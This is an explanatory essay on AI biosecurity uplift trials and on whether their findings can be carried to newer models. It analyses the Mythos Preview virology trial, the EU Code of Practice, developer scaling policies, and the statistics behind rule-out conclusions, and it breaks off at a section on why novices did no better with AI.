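# Carrying uplift trial conclusions forward to newer AI models

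## Uplift trials and the case for reusing them

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much an AI model helps people with a dangerous task. Researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary resources such as the internet, assign everyone the same task, and compare the results. The assigned task is a stand-in for the dangerous one. For example, participants might write a laboratory plan for a virus that scientists have already published on. Most public trials concern biological and chemical weapons, and AI developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards.

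Uplift trials are slow, and developers now release models much faster than anyone can run trials. A common response is to test one model with people, then argue that the conclusion also holds for later models that score no higher on cheaper, automated tests. This is the bridging argument. The model tested in the trial is the reference model, and the later one is the new model.

### What a trial measures

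A model can answer every virology question correctly and still give little uplift, if people cannot use its answers or could have found them anyway. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people working with the AI model and H is the performance of people without it. A value of 1 means the model gives no help, and a value of 2 means people do twice as well with it. If people without the model score zero, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning flag, because the model has enabled people to do a task they could not do at all without it.

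The ratio doesn't measure how good the assisted work is in absolute terms, which a safety decision depends on. In one virus reconstruction trial that Vaccaro and colleagues list, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.5 and found a ratio of 1.97, but a plan whose score nearly doubled could still fail.

Each group of participants working under the same conditions is an arm of the trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, describes the usual two arms as a treatment group with AI tools and a control group with basic internet access but no AI tools. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third arm in which the model does the task alone, so that researchers can tell whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output. Ideally, researchers assign participants to the human arms at random, because otherwise a difference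 in results might come from who the participants were.

It is also hard to keep control groups from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants can use a commercial AI model at home after hours. This raises the control group's score and makes the tested model look less helpful than it is, so a safety test would understate the risk.

An automated evaluation tests a model without human participants, for example with a set of virology questions or a long design task that the model works through using software tools. Such tests are fast and repeatable, and a developer can run them on every version of a model, but they do not measure what people manage to do with it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction. It also warns that findings from one model version may not transfer to a different model, which bears directly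 on the bridging argument.

Both kinds of test often use a helpful-only version of the model, which lacks its trained refusals. A model that refuses to answer looks incapable, so a developer must remove the refusals to measure the worst case.

### A worked example: the Mythos Preview virology trial

Anthropic ran a trial of this kind on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

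The participants were biologists with PhD-level training but no background in bioweapons or biodefence. They had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders marked each protocol on a 96-point rubric. The rubric also had 18 critical-failure gates, each for a mistake that would by itself make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the group with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

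Six participants had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 (the previous top model), and twelve had a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. A fourth arm consisted of five runs without human participants, in which Mythos Preview worked as an agent, using tools and carrying out the many steps on its own.

Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those of the internet-only group. Anthropic presents the rubric scores as a chart, and *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the card, gives mean scores ranging from 0.27 of the full mark for a control group to 0.68 for the agentic runs. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6.

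The agentic runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, and all of them scored at or above the median participant who had the same model. The comparison is not quite fair because the agent had a wider set of tools, but it suggests that many participants did not use all of the model's ability.

An earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average of 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than the trial with the newer Opus 4.6. Anthropic points out that the Opus 4.5 participants had four days instead of three. With only ten people in each group, chance could also produce a gap of that size. A difference of one critical failure between two such groups is therefore weak evidence about the models themselves.

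On two long virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and 0.91. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, Mythos Preview scored 0.574, Opus 4.6 scored 0.483, and human experts averaged 0.221. The models scored almost the same on two of these three automated tests, but people using the newer model made about a third fewer critical errors. This evidence comes from one pair of models and a noisy trial, but it is some reason not to assume that a small difference in scores means a small difference in uplift.

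The trial itself also relied on a small bridging argument. Because trials take longer than automated tests, Anthropic ran this one on a snapshot of Mythos Preview saved partway through training, then used automated scores to argue that the snapshot and the released model had comparable capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published two months later, included no such check for its human trials. Anthropic had not directly compared the earlier helpful-only version with the final model, but wrote that it expected the two to be broadly similar.

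### The two thresholds

Anthropic weighs such results against thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. A model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy known kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as teams with expert backing, develop novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. By June 2026 Anthropic had reworded CB-2 so that the test was whether the model can substitute for the scarce human experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

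For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found it hard to be confident about CB-1 and applied the matching safeguards anyway. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. The CB-2 finding is a rule-out conclusion, meaning a finding that a model's uplift lies below a stated level of concern. Rule-out conclusions are the ones worth carrying forward, since a developer that already treats its models as past a threshold has no reassuring conclusion to apply to newer ones.

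The virology trial bears mostly on CB-1 because it involved a known virus. For CB-2, Anthropic relied on expert reviewers and a separate trial in which ten PhD-level biologists with access to Mythos Preview tried to construct credible catastrophic scenarios. Outside graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

### Months for a trial, weeks for a model

Large studies with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, while the most advanced models improve from week to week. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its results appeared about six months after the last session. Trials without laboratory work are not necessarily much faster. All the work in *LLM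 Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) took place on computers, yet one group of ten novices needed two months to get through its questions.

Developers do not have that long. Anthropic began using the first early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. Between then and early December it launched ten more models, counting each Fable and Mythos pair as one because the two share the same underlying capabilities. The dates below come from the system card, Anthropic's *Release notes* and, for the November launch, its *Claude Platform release notes*.

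| Launch in 2026 | Model | Where Anthropic placed it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Its most capable model to date, for partners only |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Less capable than Mythos Preview |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Less capable than Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Its most capable model to date |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Below its Opus and Mythos classes |
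| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Close to Fable 5, at half the price |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | The most advanced for coding and knowledge work |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Level with Fable 5.1 on most work |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | A faster, cheaper complement to Opus 5.5 |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Its most capable small model |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | For demanding reasoning and long agentic tasks |

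That is one launch roughly every three weeks. If Anthropic had started an eight-week trial on the day it launched Fable 5.1, three more models would have come out before the last session and before any grading began.

The right-hand column matters as much as the dates because it shows that most of these launches were cheaper or faster models, no more capable than one Anthropic already had, at least on most work. For a model like that, a full trial seems like a lot of effort to learn something the developer thinks it already knows.

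### The bridging argument and its appeal

The argument has two premises. A trial found that the reference model's uplift is below the level of concern, and the new model scores no higher than the reference model on automated evaluations of the relevant skills. The conclusion is that the new model's uplift is also below the level of concern, so the developer can release it without another trial.

Anthropic publicly uses this kind of reasoning. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model "does not advance our capability frontier" compared with more capable Claude models. The clearest statement concerns a different threshold, for AI systems that automate research. Anthropic explains that its findings on that threshold for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 rested on "a bound inherited from a more capable prior model". Mythos 5 was more capable than any earlier model, so Anthropic had no such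 bound to rely on and assessed it directly. Anthropic also ran new uplift trials on chemical and biological risks.

The most obvious attraction is speed, since automated scores are ready long before a new trial could be. Trials are also expensive, in large part because they take the time of people who are in short supply. The three human arms of the Mythos Preview virology trial allowed for 448 hours of work by trained biologists, not counting grading. Participants are hard to reuse, because someone who has spent 16 hours on a problem is no longer a fair test of how a newcomer would do. Each repetition also exposes more people to sensitive material. Vaccaro and colleagues want access controls on the plans for such studies for much the same reason, to avoid exposing methods that others could misuse.

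Vaccaro and colleagues go further and suggest using the results of past trials to fit a regression that predicts uplift from a model's benchmark scores. Developers would then run human trials only as spot checks and when the predicted uplift passes a set limit. This seems like the right long-term goal, but their own review of public studies contains only nine uplift ratios, from four different kinds of task, which is far too few to fit a regression on several benchmarks. For now, a developer who reuses a trial is mostly relying on a comparison of scores and on judgement.

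A developer that is too cautious runs a trial it did not need, or ships a model with filters that get in the way of legitimate biologists. Being too relaxed is much worse, because the developer then releases a model that gives dangerous help nobody has measured. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so they would design trials with enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. A bridging argument comes with no such guarantee, and it also carries forward whatever the original trial missed.

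The room for error has been shrinking too. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 was still short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It released the general version, Fable 5, with new filters that detect advanced biology requests and pass them to a weaker model. A developer that wrongly applied an old rule-out conclusion to a new model could leave filters like these off. Once it noticed the mistake, it could withdraw a model it hosts, but it could not take back the help people had already received or recall weights they had downloaded.

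## Rules that allow a developer to skip a new trial

A European Union code of practice turns the bridging argument into a formal exemption, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written policy on when a model needs a new assessment. The rules differ most in which earlier model a developer may use for comparison and how much of that comparison they leave to the developer's judgement.

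### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. A company can meet those duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part relevant to uplift trials. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

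A company that signs the Code must carry out a full assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Appendix 2 lightens this work for a model that is no riskier than an earlier one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. A model has this status for one risk at a time, so it might serve as a reference for biological weapons and not for cyberattacks. Appendix 2.1 sets three conditions for a reference model:

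- It was on the market before the Commission published the chapter, or it has completed the full assessment. In the second case the developer must have found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office must have received a report on it.
- The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this for a developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would take, including the model's parameters, so a rival's closed model will hardly ever qualify.
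- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Appendix 2.2 then sets three conditions under which a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer":

- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could come about.
- The new model's scores are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, on light-weight benchmarks of both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk.
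- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk has risen.

The condition on scores is an official version of the bridging argument, and the other two conditions cover risks that scores don't measure. For example, a new model that can operate laboratory equipment might open a new route to harm without doing any better on virology questions.

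The requirement that *all* the scores be no higher matters. Mythos Preview, for example, was almost level with Claude Opus 4.6 on the two long virology tasks, but its clear lead on the image-based test would be hard to call negligible. However, the Code also lets a developer disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in risk, and the developer makes that judgement itself. The Mythos Preview trial suggested that a minor increase in scores may still bring a large increase in help.

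The developer must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model. The Code gives no figure for this margin. The requirement is hard to reconcile with the tolerance for negligible differences, because the tolerance lets the new model score slightly above the reference, while a safety margin would have it score clearly below. The tolerance is probably best read as covering only the noise in a precise test. On that reading, a developer with imprecise tests or an incomplete understanding of the reference model should look for scores well below the reference.

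Safeguards count towards the finding that a safe reference model's risks are acceptable, so a developer could use as its reference a model that it treats as past a danger threshold, as long as filters reduce the risk enough. The new model would then need filters that work about as well. An uplift trial on a helpful-only version supports a different claim, that the model gives too little help to matter even without filters. A developer that reuses an old conclusion has to be clear about which claim it is reusing.

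Under Appendix 3.5, developers normally have to test a model themselves and also bring in qualified independent evaluators. The main benefit of "similarly safe or safer" status is an exemption from bringing in those evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* mentions another exemption, from publishing summaries of safety frameworks and model reports.

Appendix 2 does not mention uplift trials, and a developer that relies on it must still assess the new model before release. The best support for also skipping the trial is a recital under which signatories need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate to the model's risks. Under another recital, however, signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A comparison of benchmark scores seems unlikely to be conclusive,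 because nobody has established how closely those scores track uplift.

### Chains of comparisons and older models

Suppose a developer fully assesses model A, clears model B because it scores at most one point higher on a 100-point benchmark, and then wants to clear model C by comparing it with B in the same way. After ten such comparisons, the latest model could score ten points above A, the only model the developer fully assessed. If the developer has to compare every model with A, no cleared model can score more than one point above A.

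Appendix 2.1 seems to rule out such a chain, because a reference model released since the Code must have completed the full assessment. The rule for replacing a reference model supports this reading. If a reference model loses its status, for instance because new evidence shows that its risks are not acceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference for the newer model. Otherwise, the developer must treat the newer model as subject to the whole Code and complete the parts of the full assessment that it had skipped or reduced. A model with skipped parts has not completed the full assessment, so it should not be able to serve as the next reference.

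Appendix 2 does not explicitly forbid the chain, though, and a developer could argue that model B completed every step that applied to it. A more defensible option would be to give B the full assessment, including outside evaluators, and use the comparison with A as part of the evidence. B would then qualify as a reference even without its own uplift trial, because the Code's appendix on model evaluations does not require one. The Code therefore does more to prevent chains of reduced assessments than chains of carried-forward trial conclusions.

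The six-month deadline is also generous. Appendix 2 does not require the developer to withdraw the newer model in the meantime. At Anthropic's recent pace of one launch every three weeks, a developer could release eight more models before the deadline, and several might depend on the same failed reference.

The rules for older models are much looser. A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can be a reference even if the developer never fully assessed it, found its risks acceptable or reported on it to the AI Office. The developer only has to know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The developer could then clear a new model by comparing it with one that nobody had tested with people. There would be no trial to carry forward, and the developer would be relying mostly on the older model's apparently harmless record.

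A reasonable defence of this is that a new model adds little danger if anyone can already use an older one with the same capabilities and safeguards. The defence is weaker if the developer has since retired the older model. The clause also matters less over time. When the Commission published the chapter, its lead drafters gave OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. Today's leading models are far more capable, so the clause can now apply only to small or cheap ones.

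### Anthropic's triggers

Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, including in system cards. The policy does not define "significantly", and Anthropic itself decides whether a model qualifies.

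This trigger leads to a published analysis, which need not include a trial. The policy requires capability evaluations but does not specify uplift trials, and the permission to omit them appears in Anthropic's system cards. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that it may omit high-effort investigations such as uplift trials for models that do not push the capability frontier. It then limited its chemical and biological testing of Sonnet 5 to automated evaluations. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated the statement and explained that, for such models, these investigations are unlikely to change the risk assessment.

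The triggers used to be more mechanical. Anthropic originally set a three-month interval between evaluations. In October 2024 it changed the trigger to either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training run. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains in algorithmic efficiency. A trigger like this can require new tests even when a developer sees no reason for them, which is useful if the developer's benchmarks have missed something.

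The short interval had drawbacks, however. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic concluded that the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

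By April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a new analysis when Anthropic publicly released a model significantly more capable than any in its most recent Risk Report. In May, Anthropic refined the rule to compare the new model with those in system cards too, so fewer releases now require a new analysis. Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, then releases a much stronger model with its own system card, then a third model about halfway in capability between that model and those in the report. The third model would need an analysis under the April wording because it is significantly more capable than everything in the Risk Report, but not under the current wording, because Anthropic has already analysed a stronger model.

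That is sensible if the analysis of the stronger model was thorough. But an analysis in a system card can itself rest on a comparison, and the policy has no equivalent of the EU's Appendix 2.1, which ties each comparison to a fully assessed model. In a long run of models, each slightly better than the last, there might never be one that is significantly more capable than all its predecessors. The Risk Reports limit this drift because Anthropic has to cover every public model in them at least once every six months. But in these reports it may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping, and it does not have to run new uplift trials.

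### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI wrote in its main policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that more frequent releases require scalable evaluations, which it can run at the pace of its releases, and periodic "deeper dives" to check that the scalable evaluations give the right answer. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published more detail in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and EU rules. OpenAI sets performance levels for its scalable evaluations in advance and treats a score at one of these levels as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. To decide whether it has, OpenAI also considers red-teaming by human experts (attempts to draw dangerous help out of the model), consultations with experts and resource-intensive evaluations by third parties.

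As written, OpenAI's framework calls for human evidence mainly when a model scores high on automated tests. The framework does not state the performance levels, so an outsider cannot tell which result would lead to deeper testing, or whether that testing would include an uplift trial. A model with low scores might get no human testing between deeper dives.

OpenAI also treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because later improvements in prompting and tools may bring out more. This is a sound precaution, but it complicates bridging arguments, because if both models' scores are lower bounds, the new model could score lower and still be more capable.

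The framework cites the EU's Appendix 2.2 only in connection with OpenAI's decision, made every six months, on whether to update its reports on its most capable models. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary for a model that is similarly safe or safer. The framework does not address whether an uplift trial of one model can replace a trial of the next.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a clearer rule about which model to compare with. Google DeepMind runs a critical capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. The assessment examines how close the model is to a critical capability level, the point at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. A later version of the same model needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if Google DeepMind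 also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

The company measures the improvement against the last checkpoint, or saved version of the model, that went through a critical capability assessment. A developer following this rule therefore cannot avoid a new assessment by spreading gains over several versions. Because the rule applies to versions of one model, its scope depends on what the company chooses to call a new model.

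Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which should give a warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines how close the model is to the critical level, with internal and external experts as needed, and prepares a response. If it judges that the model is still far from that level and the risks remain acceptable, it may simply move the alert threshold. The company may also test more often if progress is fast. Its rules for these assessments do not mention uplift trials, so it is unclear whether an alert requires one or whether an earlier trial still counts for a later version of the model.

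### The argument from proportionality

The usual defence of these rules is proportionality, the principle that scrutiny should match risk. The EU chapter takes this principle from the AI Act, and Google DeepMind (2025) described its framework as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity". For uplift trials, the argument is that specialists and time are scarce, so a developer should use them to test the model most likely to be dangerous. If the strongest model gives too little help to reach a threshold, a clearly weaker one probably does too.

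The time that evaluations take supports this. Under the Code, at least 20 working days (four weeks) is appropriate for most model evaluations. A company that launched a model every three weeks and evaluated each one for that long would always have at least one evaluation running, and often two. Anthropic's trouble with its three-month schedule suggests that test quality would suffer. One careful trial of the strongest model is probably more informative than several rushed trials of similar models.

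The EU version also gives developers a reason to do at least one assessment properly. A model that has completed the full process can serve as a reference for later ones, so assessing a flagship thoroughly reduces the work needed on the cheaper models that follow.

### Objections to the rules

The developer usually decides whether its own model qualifies for lighter treatment. The important terms are "significantly more capable", "material" and "sufficiently wide", and none has a numerical threshold. A developer that wants to release a model soon therefore has an incentive to interpret them in its own favor.

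Anthropic recognised a similar incentive in its own earlier policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that this was one justification for the February 2026 rewrite. Under the earlier policy, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached it. A trial costs less, but a company deciding whether a model pushes the frontier has the same kind of reason to answer no. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that company's April update, makes the related criticism that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

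Outside evaluators could correct for this, but the EU exemption lets a developer skip them when it has decided that little has changed. Anthropic ranked most of the models it has launched since April below or level with one it already had. If a developer like that used the exemption whenever it could, most of its new models might reach the public without an independent evaluation, and a mistaken comparison could go unnoticed for months.

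The rules also cut off the evidence that would show whether they work. Anthropic says it omits trials because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. That is reasonable if models with lower scores reliably give people less help, but checking this requires running trials on some of those models. If developers only run trials on models that push the frontier, they will rarely see a case in which a model with lower scores gave more help. Of these policies, OpenAI's comes closest to addressing the problem, because it includes periodic deeper dives, which it says are meant to validate the cheaper tests.

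Under the EU chapter, signatories are also to apply the precautionary principle, particularly where the scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment of a risk. The relation between benchmark scores and uplift fits that description well. Proportionality is still a good reason to skip a trial when the new model is far weaker than one that has been through a trial. It is a poor reason when the two models are close, or when the reference model never had a trial, and the rules leave the developer a lot of discretion in both cases.

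## Reading what the earlier trial established

A developer has to work out what the reference model's trial showed before comparing any scores. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading AI safety evaluations as a journal club reads scientific papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims those measurements support. Many uplift trials support weaker claims than a phrase like "no significant uplift" implies, and even a well-supported conclusion applies only to some later models.

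### Which later models a conclusion covers

A rule-out conclusion means that the reference model's uplift (R) is below the level of concern (L). If the new model's uplift (N) is no greater than R, then N is also below L, and the conclusion carries over. If N is greater than R, it could be above or below L, and the earlier rule-out isn't enough to determine which.

A finding of dangerous uplift carries over in the opposite direction, to new models that give at least as much help as the one tested. If R is at or above L, then N is too for these models. A weaker model may or may not be dangerous, so it needs its own evidence.

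Developers also treat some models as dangerous because they can't show that the models are safe. This precautionary classification extends to models that are at least as capable, since a developer that can't clear one model has no better grounds for clearing a stronger one. For example, Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because it was more capable than Sonnet 4.6, which the company already treated that way. The classification is not a reason to clear or restrict a weaker model.

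An inconclusive trial can therefore justify a precaution but not a release. So it matters whether a trial was inconclusive or actually ruled out uplift, and published results often leave this unclear.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a rule-out

To test for significance, researchers assume that the model makes no difference and calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they saw. If that would happen more than 5% of the time, they usually call the difference non-significant. A non-significant result is compatible with no effect, but in a small trial it may be just as compatible with a large effect.

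Six of the nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list reported only non-significant results. Four of those six gave no uplift ratio, so readers cannot tell how much uplift those four might have missed. In another of the nine, people who drafted bioweapons acquisition plans with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as people without it, but even that difference was not significant.

A confidence interval is more useful than a p-value because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. A trial rules out a concerning level of uplift only if the upper end of the interval lies below that level. If the interval includes both zero uplift and the level of concern, the trial was inconclusive, whatever its p-value.

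An equivalence test makes the same check formally. Researchers start by assuming that the uplift is at least L, and they need strong evidence to reject that assumption. Having too few participants therefore makes a finding of safety harder to reach, whereas in an ordinary significance test it makes one easier to reach. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend using two one-sided tests, in which researchers set an upper and a lower limit in advance and test the effect against each, though only the upper limit matters for a safety decision.

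A decision rule can hide the same problem. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. In the biological part, 49 people had a pre-release model from the start and 90 worked without it. The next day, 45 of those 90 revised their plans with the model's help. The researchers counted uplift as material only if the same measure of plan quality showed a statistically significant rise of at least 10% of its scale both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. They also used a stricter significance threshold because they tested many measures.

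Gupta and colleagues concluded that biology showed no material uplift. But each of these requirements makes uplift harder to declare, which reduces false alarms but makes a negative result weaker evidence of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections for multiple tests can hide real risks. To rule out material uplift, the upper end of the interval would have to be below 10% of the scale on every measure. With groups of this size, the biology data might well meet that standard, but the failure to find material uplift doesn't show that they do.

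Very small trials have the same weakness even when nobody succeeds. None of the ten biologists in Anthropic's CB-2 trial of Mythos Preview succeeded, but ten people are too few to support a rule-out on their own. If each wrote one plan, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence.

### What the 2025 laboratory trial could exclude

The eight-week trial that Hong and colleagues ran in 2025 is good to practise on because they published an interval for every task. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to have either AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). The AI group could use any of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

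Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but no protocols, and they had to work out for themselves which materials to ask for. The five tasks used low-risk materials to represent parts of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard for success. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production.

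Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The success rates below come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. The intervals come from Hong and colleagues.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
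|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
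| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The interval for the main outcome extends up to a ratio of 2.62, so the trial could not rule out that AI access more than doubles a novice's chance of completing the core tasks.

An approximate equivalence test gives a similar answer. The observed ratio is (4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79. On a logarithmic scale, its standard error is about √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65. To test the result against a limit L, calculate

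z = (ln L − ln 0.79) / 0.65

and conclude that the true ratio is below L if z is greater than 1.645, which corresponds to the 5% level. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern. For L = 5, z is 2.8, so the trial rules out a fivefold increase. It also rules out a tripling, with z at about 2.05. For a doubling, z is only 1.4 and the test fails. The smallest limit that passes is about 2.3. The approximation is crude with so few successes, and the published upper end of 2.62 is higher partly because a 95% interval sets a stricter standard.

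The answer also depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. The upper end of the interval for the difference is 6.9 percentage points. At the rate observed in the internet group, about 66 of every 1,000 novices would complete the core tasks without AI, and the trial can't exclude another 69 doing so with it. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The data exclude the predicted gap of 15 points but not the predicted ratio of 2.25.

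A commentary by one of the trial's authors, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift whose policy implications would be easier to judge now that the trial has established a baseline. A developer could say the trial ruled out a concerning uplift if it set its level of concern at 15 points, but not if it set it at a doubling. It should therefore fix both the level and the scale before it looks at the result, because afterwards it can probably find a scale on which the old trial looks reassuring.

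The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the odds doubled.

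The results for individual tasks are consistent with larger effects. Success could be up to 3.3 times as likely with AI for virus production, and up to 4.4 times for RNA measurement. The upper limit for cell culture is only 1.6, but this is weak reassurance because 55% of people succeeded without AI, so no model could have raised the ratio above about 1.8. AI might still have raised the cell culture success rate by as much as 28 percentage points. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 63% without, a significant difference.

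Other results also suggest that the models helped. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance of a positive effect at about 86%. Active Site concludes with some confidence that there was no large effect. The trial supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the models gave no help.

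Even this modest rule-out has limits that a developer must carry forward with it. It concerns novices, and METR points out that the trial directly addressed only one threat. The researchers supplied the laboratory, did not test whether participants could acquire materials, and did not ask them to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, partly because users will become better at getting help from models.

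The trial also has no single reference model, because participants used models from three developers. OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the AI text that participants generated, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. Participants got GPT-5 only on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 only on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. A developer could not fairly clear a new model by showing that it scores no higher than GPT-5, because participants did most of their work without GPT-5. The models available from the first day would be a safer basis for comparison.

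### Why the AI group did no better

Before carrying a null result forward, a developer needs to know what caused it. Some people took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by practice and struggle to put into words. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested these explanations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reviewing participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. The work was a joint project of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND.

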